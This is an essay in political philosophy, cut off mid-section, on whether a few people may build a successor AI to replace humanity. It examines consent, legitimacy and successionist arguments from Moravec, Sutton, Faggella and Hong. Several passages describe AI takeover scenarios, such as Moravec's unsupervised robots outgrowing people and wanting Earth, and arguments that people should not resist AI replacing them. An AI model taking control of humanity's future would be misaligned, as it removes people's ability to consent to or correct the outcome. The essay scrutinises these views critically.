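# May a few people decide humanity's long-term future? Consent, legitimacy and the choice of an AI successor

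## What makes a decision binding on people who did not agree to it

A successor AI is an AI, or a population of AIs, that its makers intend to replace humanity and take control of the future. Successionism is the view that this replacement would be acceptable, or even good, if the AI were valuable enough. Even if successionists are right about value, it is a separate question whether anyone has the right to act on their view and so decide for other people. Political philosophers call this right legitimacy. *Legitimacy* (Bagg and Knight, 2014) states the question in its most general form as why anyone may tell anyone else what to do.

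Suppose a small group in a company or government can build a successor AI that will preserve some human minds, perhaps a few thousand, while everyone else faces a serious risk of death. The group sincerely believes, with some evidence, that the resulting future will be far better than any humans could make for themselves. The deciders are the people who make the choice, the preserved are those whose minds or lives the plan keeps, and the exposed are those who bear the risk. These groups can overlap, and this matters because a decider who runs the same risk as everyone else is in a different position from one who has reserved a place for himself among the preserved.

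People who argue about such plans often treat three questions as one: whether the outcome is good, whether it is permissible to bring it about in this way, and whether these people had the right to decide. A neighbour who repaints a house while its owner is on holiday may have improved it and harmed nobody, but the choice of colour was still the owner's. Conversely, a parliament with the right to pass a law may pass a bad one.

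### Justification and legitimacy

The American philosopher A. John Simmons distinguishes justification from legitimacy in *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), an article about the state. He treats justification as a matter of answering objections. On a moral theory that demands the best available act, one has to show that no alternative is better. On a less demanding theory, it is enough to show that the act breaks no moral rule. Both arguments concern the merits of what is being justified, whereas legitimacy concerns the relationship between a state and its subjects. Simmons defines a state's legitimacy as its exclusive right to impose duties on its subjects, to have them comply, and to use force if they do not.

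Simmons argues that merit alone does not create that right. A business can be efficient, generous and worth having, but it has no right to enrol a stranger and send him the bill. Treating people well, or giving them benefits they did not ask for, does not create a right to direct them either. Following the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, Simmons holds that this right requires their free consent. A state may therefore have authority over a resident who has consented and none over a neighbour who has not.

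This standard is severe when applied to the choice of a successor AI. If ten thousand people sign up to have their minds preserved, their signatures may give the deciders some rights over them, but no new rights over the other eight billion people. Simmons, again following Locke, also holds that nobody can bind himself by consenting to an immoral arrangement, so the signatures may not bind even the people who signed.

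Applying ideas about state authority to AI builders takes some care, since the builders need not order anybody to do anything. It helps to ask what the people exposed to their decision may do in response. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority*, philosophers use "legitimate authority" in several senses, the weakest of which is a moral justification for using force. An army that occupies a country in a just war may have that justification, and the inhabitants may still be justified in trying to escape. A fuller kind of authority puts people under a duty to obey, or at least a duty not to interfere. Someone exposed to the decision who tries to cut the power before the launch may well be entitled to do so if the deciders have at most a justification for their plan, but he wrongs somebody if their decision is binding. To claim that it is binding, the deciders need consent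 or something that can take its place.

Some philosophers reject Simmons's separation. Immanuel Kant argued that people can enjoy their rights only under common laws, so everyone has a duty to enter a state, whether or not they agree to it. On this argument, whatever justifies the state also makes it legitimate. Simmons replies that Kant never explains how a peaceful outsider injures people who already have the security they want. Even if Simmons's objection fails, Kant's argument is of little use to the deciders, because he derives the duty to submit from the state's protection of everyone's rights, and the deciders' plan takes protection away from the exposed. Thomas Hobbes's theory doesn't help them either. He thought that a threatening power could acquire rightful rule simply by making people promise to obey, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*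 (2010), he also held that a sovereign's authority lasts only as long as he protects his subjects.

A more moderate doubt is that the quality of a decision may affect the right to make it. In *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy* (2023), Peter considers an elected government that fails to protect its people from climate change, and argues that legitimacy does not rest on respect for the citizens' will alone. This seems plausible, but it adds a condition for the deciders to meet without removing the original one.

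### Raz and authority as a service

Joseph Raz's theory suits the deciders best. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz asks how one person could ever be justified in subjecting his will to another's. His answer, the "service conception", is that an authority earns its standing by helping people act on the reasons they already have. Someone with no training in chemistry will avoid dangerous medicines more reliably by following a competent regulator than by judging each drug for himself, and that is why the regulator's rules bind him. Once he accepts the regulator's authority, he should treat its rules as replacing the considerations it has already weighed for him, not as further considerations to weigh.

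In Raz's account, consent helps make an authority legitimate only in marginal cases, where the authority would otherwise fall just short (Kirby 2017, *The Service Conception*).

An AI company might use the theory to defend making the decision itself. It could argue that everyone now alive is going to die, that a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability in practically every field) might prevent this, and that the company understands the odds better than the public does, so people would serve their own interests best by leaving the decision to the company. The philosopher Nick Bostrom does not make this argument about authority, but he makes a point similar to its first step in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

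Raz's other conditions count against letting a few people decide. He held that authority is not legitimate where it matters more that people decide for themselves than that they decide correctly. Most people would say this of choosing a spouse, and it is hard to see why it would not also be true of the continuation of their own species. An authority must also base its directives on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to the people subject to it, and a firm chasing a commercial lead has not made that attempt. Raz later held that subjects must also be able to find out that an authority is legitimate, which they could not do if the launch were secret.

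It is unclear how much we can rely on this last condition. Kirby finds that Raz requires it in some of his writings and takes positions inconsistent with it in others. Placani (2021) doubts that any authority can feasibly satisfy it. If none can, ordinary governments fail it along with AI companies, and we learn little about either by applying it.

Raz's view of reasons creates a deeper difficulty for anyone who hopes to use him against the successionist. He thought that a person's reasons are facts, which may hold whether or not the person believes in them. A successionist can claim that the exposed have a reason they haven't yet noticed to make way for something more valuable. The service conception does not rule this out, so an opponent has to dispute the supposed reason itself. The service conception also gives no special standing to a vote. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*,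 objects that Raz cannot explain why a democratic decision should bind people apart from its results. If five engineers and a world assembly would serve people's reasons equally well, the theory gives no obvious ground for preferring the assembly.

### What counts as consent

Suppose the deciders do need consent. A person's agreement changes what others may do to him only if four conditions hold. He must have the relevant information, including the size of the risk. He must agree voluntarily, without threats or manipulation. He must be competent to understand and weigh the choice. And he must have a real option to refuse. Simmons allows that people may bind themselves by foolish agreements, so long as they are free and informed when they make them.

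In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a case in which all four hold. A taxi driver wants to jump an opening bridge to save five minutes, at a one per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. He asks his passengers first, and they know the odds and can say no and wait. Häggström wrote this in August 2025, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, and observed that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked few or perhaps none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

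It would be hard to get valid consent from the people exposed to the risk. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe, so they could be told only that experts disagree widely. Many of them are young children, who are too young to consent. Consent might also not be voluntary, because a group able to build a successor AI may also be able to use AI to win people over. Simmons makes this point more generally against the view, common among social scientists since Max Weber, that a government is legitimate if its people believe it is. If belief were enough, a government could make itself legitimate by indoctrinating people.

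The option to refuse causes the most trouble. If refusal stops the project, a single objector can block anything that affects the whole world, and Häggström accepts that this would have halted technological progress. If refusal does not stop the project, the objector bears the risk anyway. Häggström reports the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's argument that this second arrangement is not informed consent, because it leaves individuals "without the right to opt out". Häggström concludes that the medical model does not fit decisions on this scale, and asks for democratic approval by the population at large, a form of collective consent that binds even those who voted against. Other philosophers look to hypothetical consent, the agreement that people would give under ideal conditions. Both are substitutes for the consent the taxi driver obtained, and each needs its own defence.

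### Tacit consent and the sleeping passenger

Locke faced a version of this problem, since hardly anyone has signed an agreement to obey a government. He answered in the *Second Treatise of Government* that people also consent tacitly. Anyone who uses any part of a government's territory, even a traveller on the highway, agrees to obey its laws for as long as he is there. A man who has given only this tacit consent may give up his land and leave, either to join another commonwealth or to found a new one in an empty part of the world.

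David Hume replied in his essay "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that one might as well say a man freely accepts a captain's rule by remaining on the ship, although others carried him aboard while he slept and he could leave only by leaping into the sea and drowning. Hume had in mind the poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages. Staying at home is no evidence that such a man agrees, because he has no reasonable alternative.

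Some still defend residence as a sign of consent, but Simmons does not. He notes that states now claim virtually all habitable land, so Locke's empty places no longer exist. A modern dissenter can at best exchange one government for another. Someone who objects to a successor AI cannot escape it even by moving, because the danger covers the whole planet.

Using AI products does not amount to tacit consent to a risk of extinction either, though the deciders could point out that hundreds of millions of people use them without complaint. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe has agreed only to terms of service, and giving up the chatbot would leave them just as exposed to that risk.

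Hume thought that governments get their authority from the good they do. A defender of the successor AI could say the same about the few people who choose it, which raises the question of whose good counts.

### Whose good counts

On a person-affecting view, one judges outcomes by how they affect particular people, which in the models of AI risk means people now alive. On an impersonal view, one judges outcomes by the total value they contain, whoever enjoys it. The difference can be very large. Häggström works through a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths. Counting also the 10<sup>16</sup> people who might one day live on Earth, a figure that Bostrom considers conservative, it is 10 billion. (Häggström himself is wary of resting much on sums that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss.)

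The impersonal view does not always favour caution. It makes extinction far worse if nothing of value follows, but it also allows the happiness of AI minds to make up for the loss of human ones, as many succession
arguments require. The person-affecting view gives the living no reason to make way for anyone, but it may still favour a gamble that could greatly extend their lives. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and cautions in the forum version that the best timing, all things considered, would also depend on factors he leaves out.

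Both views rank outcomes, but neither settles who may choose among them. Häggström makes essentially this complaint in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objecting that Bostrom weighs the gains and losses of living people without mentioning their consent. One could accept every number in such a calculation and still deny that the person who did it has the right to act on it.

### Decisions that nobody can correct

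Philosophers developed theories of legitimacy for governments, whose mistakes people can later correct. Locke held that rulers keep their authority only while they stay within the terms on which people consented to it. In a democracy, elections let people correct mistakes, and the losing side has more reason to accept a result because it may win the next time. Even Kant, who denied that subjects may ever rebel, insisted that they must be free to criticise the ruler in print.

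Extinction would leave no one to discover the error, withdraw consent or compensate the victims. A successor AI could have much the same effect without killing anybody, if it took control of the future and the surviving humans could not take it back. A power that people would tolerate in a government for four years therefore needs a much stronger justification when a single use of it cannot be undone.

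Waiting also has irreversible consequences. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that arrives ten years late cannot help those who died in the meantime. He is right that delay has victims, and not all of them consented to it. But a society that waits can change its mind next year, which it could not do after a launch that destroyed it. This difference is little comfort to someone who is already old, and it does not rule out every irreversible decision. It does support placing a heavier burden of justification on anyone who wants to decide now on behalf of people who could otherwise have decided later.

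Four questions apply these points to a particular case. Who decides, and do they bear the risk themselves? Who is exposed to the risk, and does that include people who cannot consent, such as children or future generations? Can those exposed refuse, either by avoiding the risk or by stopping the project? Can the decision be undone if it turns out to be wrong?

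## Proposals to let AI replace humanity

The people who have proposed or welcomed succession, some of whom build AI, disagree about whether humans would die out or only lose control of the future. They also disagree about whether anyone needs to bring succession about or it will happen anyway. They have written mostly about how good the successors would be, unlike people who favour extinction as a way to end suffering. Their remarks about people who object are brief, and several come from interviews in which someone else raised the subject.

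### What successionists have said

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the best-known early statement of the idea that AI should replace humanity. In *Mind Children* (1988) he looks forward to a "postbiological" world in which cultural change has swept the human race away, "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He argues that once machines can maintain and improve themselves, they will pass culture from one generation to the next without needing people. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of the later book *Robot*, he concludes that humans should give these "mind children" every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He expects that people could first build "tame" superintelligences to look after them for a while in a comfortable retirement.

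In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for *Wired*, the science fiction writer Charles Platt reports asking Moravec about the rights of people who do not welcome this kind of progress. "They'll get used to it!" Moravec answered. He added that nobody would have to take part. He said people would choose whether to buy a housecleaning robot, then whether to upgrade to one that learns, and later to one that claims to be conscious.

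Moravec's own forecast undermines this reassurance, because people who had never bought a robot would be no safer than those who had. In the forecast, a company goes bankrupt and abandons its robot research division in space. The machines there compete and evolve without supervision, surpass the ones on Earth, and eventually want the planet for their own purposes. Moravec told Platt that he did not think humanity would last long after that, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

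Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes press accounts of an argument at Elon Musk's birthday celebration in 2015, where Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human. These are second-hand accounts of a private conversation and give little evidence of what Page would defend at length, but his charge is serious and people have continued to discuss it.

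Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the training of AI through reward), argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable. His argument has four parts: no government or organisation speaks for humanity or can impose one plan on it; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions; they will not stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. In his view, the successors might be AIs or people augmented by AI. Sutton thinks humanity should be proud of them, and in a talk called *The future of AI* (2026) he recommended meeting this future "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

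Even if all four claims are true, people still have a great deal to decide, such as which AI takes over, how soon and on what terms. Inevitability also doesn't justify bringing an outcome about, just as the fact that everyone will die doesn't excuse killing anyone. Sutton's first claim, that there is no agreed view about how to run the world, is a problem for anyone who would build a successor on humanity's behalf, because the builder could not be acting on an agreed view.

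Sutton says more about objectors than Moravec does, and is more sympathetic to them. He warned against "entitlement" among humans who think they should always have the future their own way because they were here first. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that keeping powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and that people should not resist the rise of AI. But he also told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which he called very important. This is hard to reconcile with his other views, because if nobody can stop succession, the people who would refuse it do not get to choose.

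Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, treats succession as a goal. In *A Blissful Successor Beyond Darwinian Life*, an episode of his podcast, he presents his "worthy successor" series as a search for posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future". In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the subject at the New York Academy of Sciences. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he suggested in a talk there that consciousness is a flame and may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He said that humanity carries it for now, but that if AI could carry it further and have experiences no human could, perhaps humans should let it. He contrasted such "cosmic" questions with those that would "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes".

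One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI should remain a tool, and Faggella told him that he was brave to have come. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told the reporter that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, and that only a select group of people would make it through. A researcher from one of the large AI companies said that it was fine if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. The reporter had agreed to name only the keynote speakers. Vox also mentions the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible, and who has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

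It is hard to say how common these views are. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who gave successionism its name, estimated in 2024 that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, would accept causing human extinction in the service of other goals. This is his impression from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, not a survey result, and people may express such views more readily than they would act on them. He worries about even so small a share because successionists do not need to persuade anyone else. Solving the technical problem of making AI obedient would not help, since an obedient AI would also obey a successionist.

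### The value argument

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that benefits so much more from every resource than anyone else that utilitarians would have to sacrifice all of humanity to it. He thought this counted against utilitarianism. In *Group prioritarianism* (2024), Hong takes up Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's suggestion that AI could create real utility monsters. Digital minds may be cheap to run, and they might live through hundreds of subjective years in a short time. Bostrom and Shulman call such creatures "super-beneficiaries", which Hong shortens to "supers".

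With supers in the picture, the successionist can argue as follows:

1. An AI could turn a given quantity of resources into far more well-being than a human could.
2. A world that contains more well-being is better.
3. The best world is therefore one in which AIs have all the resources and humans have none.
4. People ought to bring about the best world they can.

The conclusion is that people ought to let AI replace them, but each step of the argument is open to dispute. Nobody knows whether AI can have any well-being at all, and Hong grants the first claim only to test whether human survival can be justified in the hardest case. Astral Codex Ten raises the possibility that only a few kinds of information processing are conscious and that the most capable AIs might not be among them. If the people deciding were wrong about this, they would have given up everything of value and left a universe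 in which nobody feels anything.

The second claim has more support than one might expect. Hong supposes that the resources that keep one happy human alive could support ten supers, each with a hundred times as much well-being. Beneficent replacement is the principle that swapping that human for those ten always makes a population better. It implies that if we start with a hundred humans and swap them one at a time, each swap is an improvement. If "better than" is also transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), the best of these populations is the one with no humans.

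A theory of value must reject beneficent replacement to avoid the conclusion. Hong considers only welfarist theories, which hold that well-being alone makes a world good, and finds that hardly any of them reject beneficent replacement.

| Theory | What makes a population better | Is the swap an improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| Totalism | More well-being in total | Yes |
| Averagism | More well-being per head | Yes |
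| Prioritarianism | More well-being, with extra weight for the worst off | Yes |
| Critical-level theory | More well-being above a threshold that each life must clear | Yes, unless even the supers fall below the threshold |
| Weak person-affecting view | Benefits to particular people, along with other values | It can be |
| Strong person-affecting view | Only benefits to particular people | No, the two populations cannot be compared |

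Even prioritarianism, which was meant to protect those who have least, favors the supers. A simple version adds up the square roots of everyone's well-being, so that each further gain counts for less. Each super has a hundred times the human's well-being, and the square root of a hundred is ten, so each counts for ten times as much as the human and the ten of them together count for a hundred times as much. The weighting shrinks their advantage from a thousandfold to a hundredfold but doesn't reverse it. Even if well-being above the best human level counted for nothing, ten lives at that level would still outweigh one.

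Hong claims in his abstract that every welfarist theory "on the market" recommends giving everything to the AIs, but in the article itself he makes an exception for strong person-affecting views. On those views, creating a super does not improve the world, because the super did not exist before and so is not made better off. Hong finds this unsatisfying because it implies only that the two futures cannot be compared, and he wants to say that replacing humanity would be worse. This limitation matters less when the humans are already alive. If the deciders kill a living person, he is worse off than if he had lived on beside the AIs, and a person-affecting view can condemn the killing for that reason.

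Hong's alternative is group prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to worse-off groups instead of worse-off individuals. The goodness of a population is the sum

O(X) = g(w<sub>s</sub>(x<sub>s</sub>)) + g(w<sub>h</sub>(x<sub>h</sub>)),

where x<sub>s</sub> and x<sub>h</sub> are the shares of resources that go to supers and to humans, w<sub>s</sub> and w<sub>h</sub> turn those shares into each group's total well-being, and g is a concave function, which means that it rises more and more slowly. Once the supers have a great deal, a little more for them adds less goodness than the same resources would add if humans had them.

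How much humanity keeps depends on g. Suppose supers are a thousand times more efficient. If g is the square root, the best division gives humans about 0.1 per cent of the universe's resources and supers the rest. If g is the natural logarithm, each side gets half, because the logarithm turns the supers' thousandfold advantage into an added constant, which doesn't affect which division is best.

Hong openly acknowledges problems with his theory. If splitting a population into groups could make it better, one could improve the world by slightly oppressing bald people so that they became a separate group. To avoid this conclusion, he holds that populations containing different groups cannot be compared. That lets him say that humanity has no duty to create supers, and that once they exist it would be worse if humanity died out. But it also means that creating a group by oppressing people does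 not make the world worse. Hong has no full account of which groups count, either. And his theory can favour adding one mediocre life to a small royal elite over doubling the well-being of an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, if that population is large enough to have more total well-being than the elite.

Hong usefully shows that a welfarist need not be a successionist. But he does so by choosing a theory that gives the right answer, as he more or less admits when he says that "sacrifices must be made for the sake of human survival". A successionist who is happy with totalism has no reason to follow him. It would also be odd if people's claim to go on living depended on how sharply a curve bends. Hong allows that there may be reasons against replacement unrelated to the value of the outcome, but he leaves them aside because he also wants to persuade people who do not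 accept them.

### Preferring one's own kind

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, a preference she thinks evolution built into her. She grants that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value on which only biological humans count. But she would not let anyone kill or sterilise her relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people, and she thinks successionists are asking her to agree to much the same thing on a larger scale. She would accept very gradual improvement if each generation came from the last and approved of the next, and she would think it worthwhile to build a good successor if extinction were nearly certain anyway.

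The obvious reply is that evolution has also given people preferences they do well to suppress, such as the urge to hurt rivals. Preferring one's own race may have a similar origin, but that would not justify it. This comparison supports the charge of speciesism. If species is as irrelevant to moral worth as skin colour, favouring humans because they are human is prejudice.

Astral Codex Ten answers the charge of bigotry with a thought experiment in which a fleet of aliens, more advanced than humans and just as conscious, is coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. Hardly anyone would think it bigoted to fight back. Nor would it have been racist for Native Americans to object to English colonists wiping them out. On this view, the objection to replacement rests on people's rights to life, liberty and property, which they have no matter how impressive the newcomers are.

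This is a good answer to succession by force. It gives Panickssery's position less support, because she also wants humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died, and a right to life does not guarantee that. Her position looks stronger if we distinguish ignoring an existing AI's suffering from declining to build a new AI, since the word "speciesism" is used for both. Ignoring an existing AI's suffering because it is not human may well be prejudiced, but an AI that nobody has built has no interests to neglect. Panickssery could treat every existing AI fairly and still decline to build the ones that would replace her grandchildren. A successionist who holds the impersonal view will answer that failing to create so much happiness is itself a loss. But that is a disagreement about value, and she can take her side of it without being prejudiced.

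### Whether the successors could be "us"

Several successionists deny that they are proposing extinction. Moravec told Platt that the robots would be "a continuation of us", and would no more mean the end of humanity than a new generation of children means the end of their parents' generation. Sutton told Patel that whether to regard AIs as part of humanity is "our choice", and that people could celebrate them as offspring or be horrified by them as strangers.

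This argument has some merit. Humanity has already changed a great deal, and few people would call it extinction if their remote descendants had unfamiliar bodies or stranger minds. Astral Codex Ten suggests what a successor would need before humans could think of it as an heir. It would have to be conscious and care about things like art, science and philosophy for their own sake, and it would preferably consist of distinct individuals rather than a hive mind. A machine that converts the galaxy into paperclips would meet none of these conditions, even if it had learned everything it knew from human books. The same problem applies to the AI company researcher's remark about training text, because learning from human work does not by itself make a machine humanity's heir.

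Astral Codex Ten doubts that humans and AIs will merge and so remove the question of whether AI should replace humanity. People have not merged with their swords, cars or laptops, and merging with AI would mean rewiring so much of the brain that it is unclear whose brain it would be. In chess, human grandmasters paired with computers beat computers alone for about ten years after Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, but now the human adds nothing.

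Even if the successors met every condition, kinship would not make it safe to hand them power. Patel pointed out to Sutton that the Nazis were human, and that people would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Kinship would not make it permissible to kill the older generation either. Children normally live alongside their parents and then outlive them, and if they killed their parents instead, nobody would think the family's survival a defence. If AI replaced people by killing them, calling it part of humanity might change whether the event counted as extinction, but those people would still be dead. The same applies to uploading, where a copy of one person's mind might survive in a computer while her neighbours died.

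Sutton's "our" refers to everyone. If AI's standing as family depends on humanity's acceptance, a few engineers cannot settle the question by announcing that they accept it.

### From "better" to "we may do it"

The fourth step of the value argument is that people ought to bring about the best world they can. This is consequentialism, which Hong openly assumes. Under it, who may decide is not a separate question, because anyone able to produce the best outcome ought to do so. Most people do not live by such a rule. A surgeon who could save five patients with the organs of one healthy visitor would produce a better outcome by taking them, but she would still have no right to do so. A successionist may answer that the stakes in replacing humanity are incomparably larger. But that answer gives the most power over others to whoever makes the largest claims about the future, and nobody can check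 those claims in advance.

Many successionists would probably make a more modest case, that they want a certain future, other people want a different one, and their own wishes deserve to count like anyone else's. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) helps to show how far this argument extends. Mill thought that a person should be free to act as he likes where his conduct affects only himself, or affects others only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". A successionist may therefore leave his money to an AI project, take a chatbot's advice on every decision, or try to persuade his friends to do the same. His neighbours may find this repellent, but Mill did not think that gave them a right to stop him.

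Mill denied that anyone could validly sell himself into slavery, even though that choice concerns his own affairs. He would have had doubts about an irrevocable promise to obey an AI. Succession also reaches far beyond the successionist's own affairs. Mill compared a man's feeling for his own opinion to an owner's wish to keep his purse, and another man's offence at that opinion to a thief's wish to take it. He thought the two were not on a par. The successionist's wish that others should make way seems much more like the thief's.

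Ronald Dworkin drew a related distinction in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) between personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity, and external preferences, which are about what other people should get. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some residents want to swim. Others never swim but want the pool because they admire athletes or think the theatre immoral. Dworkin argued that counting the non-swimmers' preferences is a form of double counting, because the swimmers then benefit from other people's good opinion of them as well as from their own preferences. He held that how much someone gets should not depend on how highly others think of him or his way of life.

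The wish that AI should have the universe is an external preference, at least when held by someone who does not expect to be there. So even if a billion people sincerely held it, Dworkin would not let it outweigh the personal preferences of those who want to live. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in 1979 that including external preferences is not double counting, since each person's preference counts once, whatever it is about. Hart seems to be right about the counting, but his objection does not answer Dworkin's underlying concern that people should not lose their share, let alone their lives, because others think that someone else deserves it more.

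Successionists might also appeal to the depth of their commitment, since some would give up their own lives for a successor they think worthy. T. M. Scanlon addressed this kind of appeal in "Preference and Urgency" (1975). He imagined a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon held that the man's claim on others for help with the monument is still weaker than a claim for help in getting enough to eat would be, even if both required the same sacrifice from them. What people owe each other depends on how urgent an interest is by standards they can share, and the strength of a desire does not settle how urgent the interest is.

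A successor AI is like that monument. Its admirers may be willing to starve for it, which shows that they are serious, but this gives nobody else a duty to contribute. The deciders would also take other people's food, and perhaps their lives, without asking, which is far more than Scanlon's man wanted when he asked his neighbours for help.

Successionists can fairly reply that their opponents also have wishes about everybody's future. Panickssery's wish that humans go on existing long after her death is as much an external preference as Faggella's hope for a worthy successor. If opponents succeed in banning the technology, they too will have decided for people who did not agree. Sutton was criticizing people who want to keep control for humanity when he told Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way.

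The reply is partly right. Refusal restricts researchers who want to build, and it may deprive some sick people of a cure that advanced AI would have found in time. Both groups lose something in their own lives, so Mill and Dworkin would have to count those losses. But most of the people at risk want to stay alive, keep what they own and see their children grow up. These personal preferences favor refusal, and they are at least as urgent as anything the builders want. Refusal is also the only one of the two choices that people can later reverse.

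Dividing the universe might satisfy many people on both sides. Humans could keep the solar system and the nearby stars, and AIs could have the distant galaxies, which few people plan to use. Hong's square-root calculation would give humans a far smaller share than most would think fair, but even a thousandth of the universe would be vastly more than humanity has now. The arrangement would work only if the AIs kept to it and building them did not put the human share at risk. It would also not settle disputes about what happens inside each region. People who think it monstrous to create minds that suffer would still object if those minds were a billion light years away.

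For the same reason, opponents cannot rely only on the arguments from Mill and Dworkin, which protect living people from having others dispose of their lives and protect the species only as a consequence. Suppose that nobody died early, everyone who wanted children had them, and AIs inherited the Earth only after the last human had died in old age. Anyone who still objected would have to explain what was wrong with that future without claiming that it had cut anyone's life short.

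## Human extinction imposed by one person or agreed by everyone

Suppose humanity comes to an end, with no AIs to inherit the Earth. In one version, a single person kills everybody without their consent, painlessly and without warning, to spare them further suffering. In another, everybody freely decides to have no more children, and the last people die in old age. Consent is not the only difference between the two versions, because only the first cuts lives short. We therefore need further cases to tell how much of the moral difference is due to consent.

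### The ruler's painless weapon

Simon Knutsson reports in *The World Destruction Argument* (2019) that Ingemar Hedenius used the first version, in Swedish, in 1955. Hedenius directed it against his own moral theory, which held that no amount of good can make up for certain evils. The better-known English version, in R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), is an objection to Karl Popper. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper proposed replacing the goal of the greatest happiness for the greatest number with the least avoidable suffering for all. He thought that pleasure could not outweigh pain, especially another person's pain. Smart named this principle negative utilitarianism and imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying a natural death. The weapon would prevent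 that suffering and cause none, so a negative utilitarian has to hold that the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart thought using it would be wicked. His argument doesn't depend on a gloomy view of life, because the prospect of a single toothache would be enough to create the duty.

Popper had listed this principle alongside two others, "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny". Toby Ord points out in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013) that Popper meant all three as practical guides for public policy. Smart granted that a ruler who destroyed the world might count as a tyrant. But he thought that people oppose tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, and nobody would be alive to suffer that misery once the ruler had used the weapon.

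That answer works only if tyranny is wrong solely because of the misery it later causes. Someone who thinks a ruler wrongs his subjects by disposing of their lives without asking them can condemn him even if no misery follows. But that person has given up negative utilitarianism as a complete moral theory, which is the conclusion Smart wanted.

Classical utilitarians count happiness as well as suffering, so they can say that the ruler destroys many lives that would have contained much joy. But their verdict then depends on the balance of happiness and suffering. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that only a pessimist like Schopenhauer, who believed that sentient beings are mostly more miserable than happy, could reach the ruler's conclusion from the classical theory. Knutsson replies that much less pessimism is enough. Even if the people now alive were happy on balance, the classical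 theory would still recommend killing them if the future as a whole contained more suffering than happiness, or if something happier could replace them.

### Killing and replacement

Dale Jamieson described the second possibility in 1984 as an argument that philosophers had already used against utilitarianism. If only total happiness matters, a utilitarian cannot object to painlessly killing everyone now alive, as long as equally happy people take their place who would not otherwise have lived. According to Knutsson, philosophers have barely mentioned this argument since, although they still cite Smart's.

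Killing is right under classical and negative utilitarianism in different circumstances. Suppose that, if nobody interferes, humanity's future will contain 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, while a population of new beings would have 1,000 and 50. A classical utilitarian subtracts suffering from happiness and gets 90 for humanity and 950 for the new beings, so anyone able to kill humanity and replace it ought to do so. A negative utilitarian compares only the suffering, 10 against 50, and forbids the replacement, but would still approve of killing everyone without replacing them. Knutsson also describes a paradise without suffering, where under classical utilitarianism someone should kill the inhabitants if slightly happier beings would replace them.

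Defenders of either theory can reply that such killing would hardly ever be the best option in practice. Killing only humans would leave room for more wild animals, many of which lead short and painful lives, and creatures that suffer might evolve again even if all life ended. Knutsson thinks an AI able to kill everyone would probably spread into space and create far more sentient beings, which gives a negative utilitarian a strong reason not to build one. A classical utilitarian also has reason to be careful, since a failed attempt could lose an enormous amount of future happiness. But Knutsson accepts that someone might one day feel sure enough of an AI's values for either theory to recommend letting it kill everyone.

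Utilitarians also say that people usually do more good by following ordinary moral rules than by working out the consequences each time, and that a person brought up on such rules would never destroy the world. Knutsson answers that the killing would still not be wrong under utilitarianism if it really had the best consequences. He adds that a president or the head of a company, whose decisions affect vast amounts of well-being, is the sort of person who might do more good by calculating.

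Knutsson finds killing to prevent suffering less objectionable than killing to create happiness. He compares it with putting down an injured animal, or with a police officer shooting someone who is about to commit murder. Neither comparison does much to justify the ruler's act. His subjects, unlike the person the officer shoots, have attacked nobody, and he could ask most of them what they want, which a vet cannot do with an animal.

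Knutsson succeeds in showing that the two theories are about equally vulnerable. Neither formula accounts for whether people agreed to what happened to them. A utilitarian who counts desires could include everyone's wish to go on living, but enough new beings with satisfied desires would outweigh that too.

### If everyone stopped having children

In the second version, everyone alive decides, with full information and under no pressure, to have no more children. Nobody kills anyone, and the population falls to zero over about 120 years.

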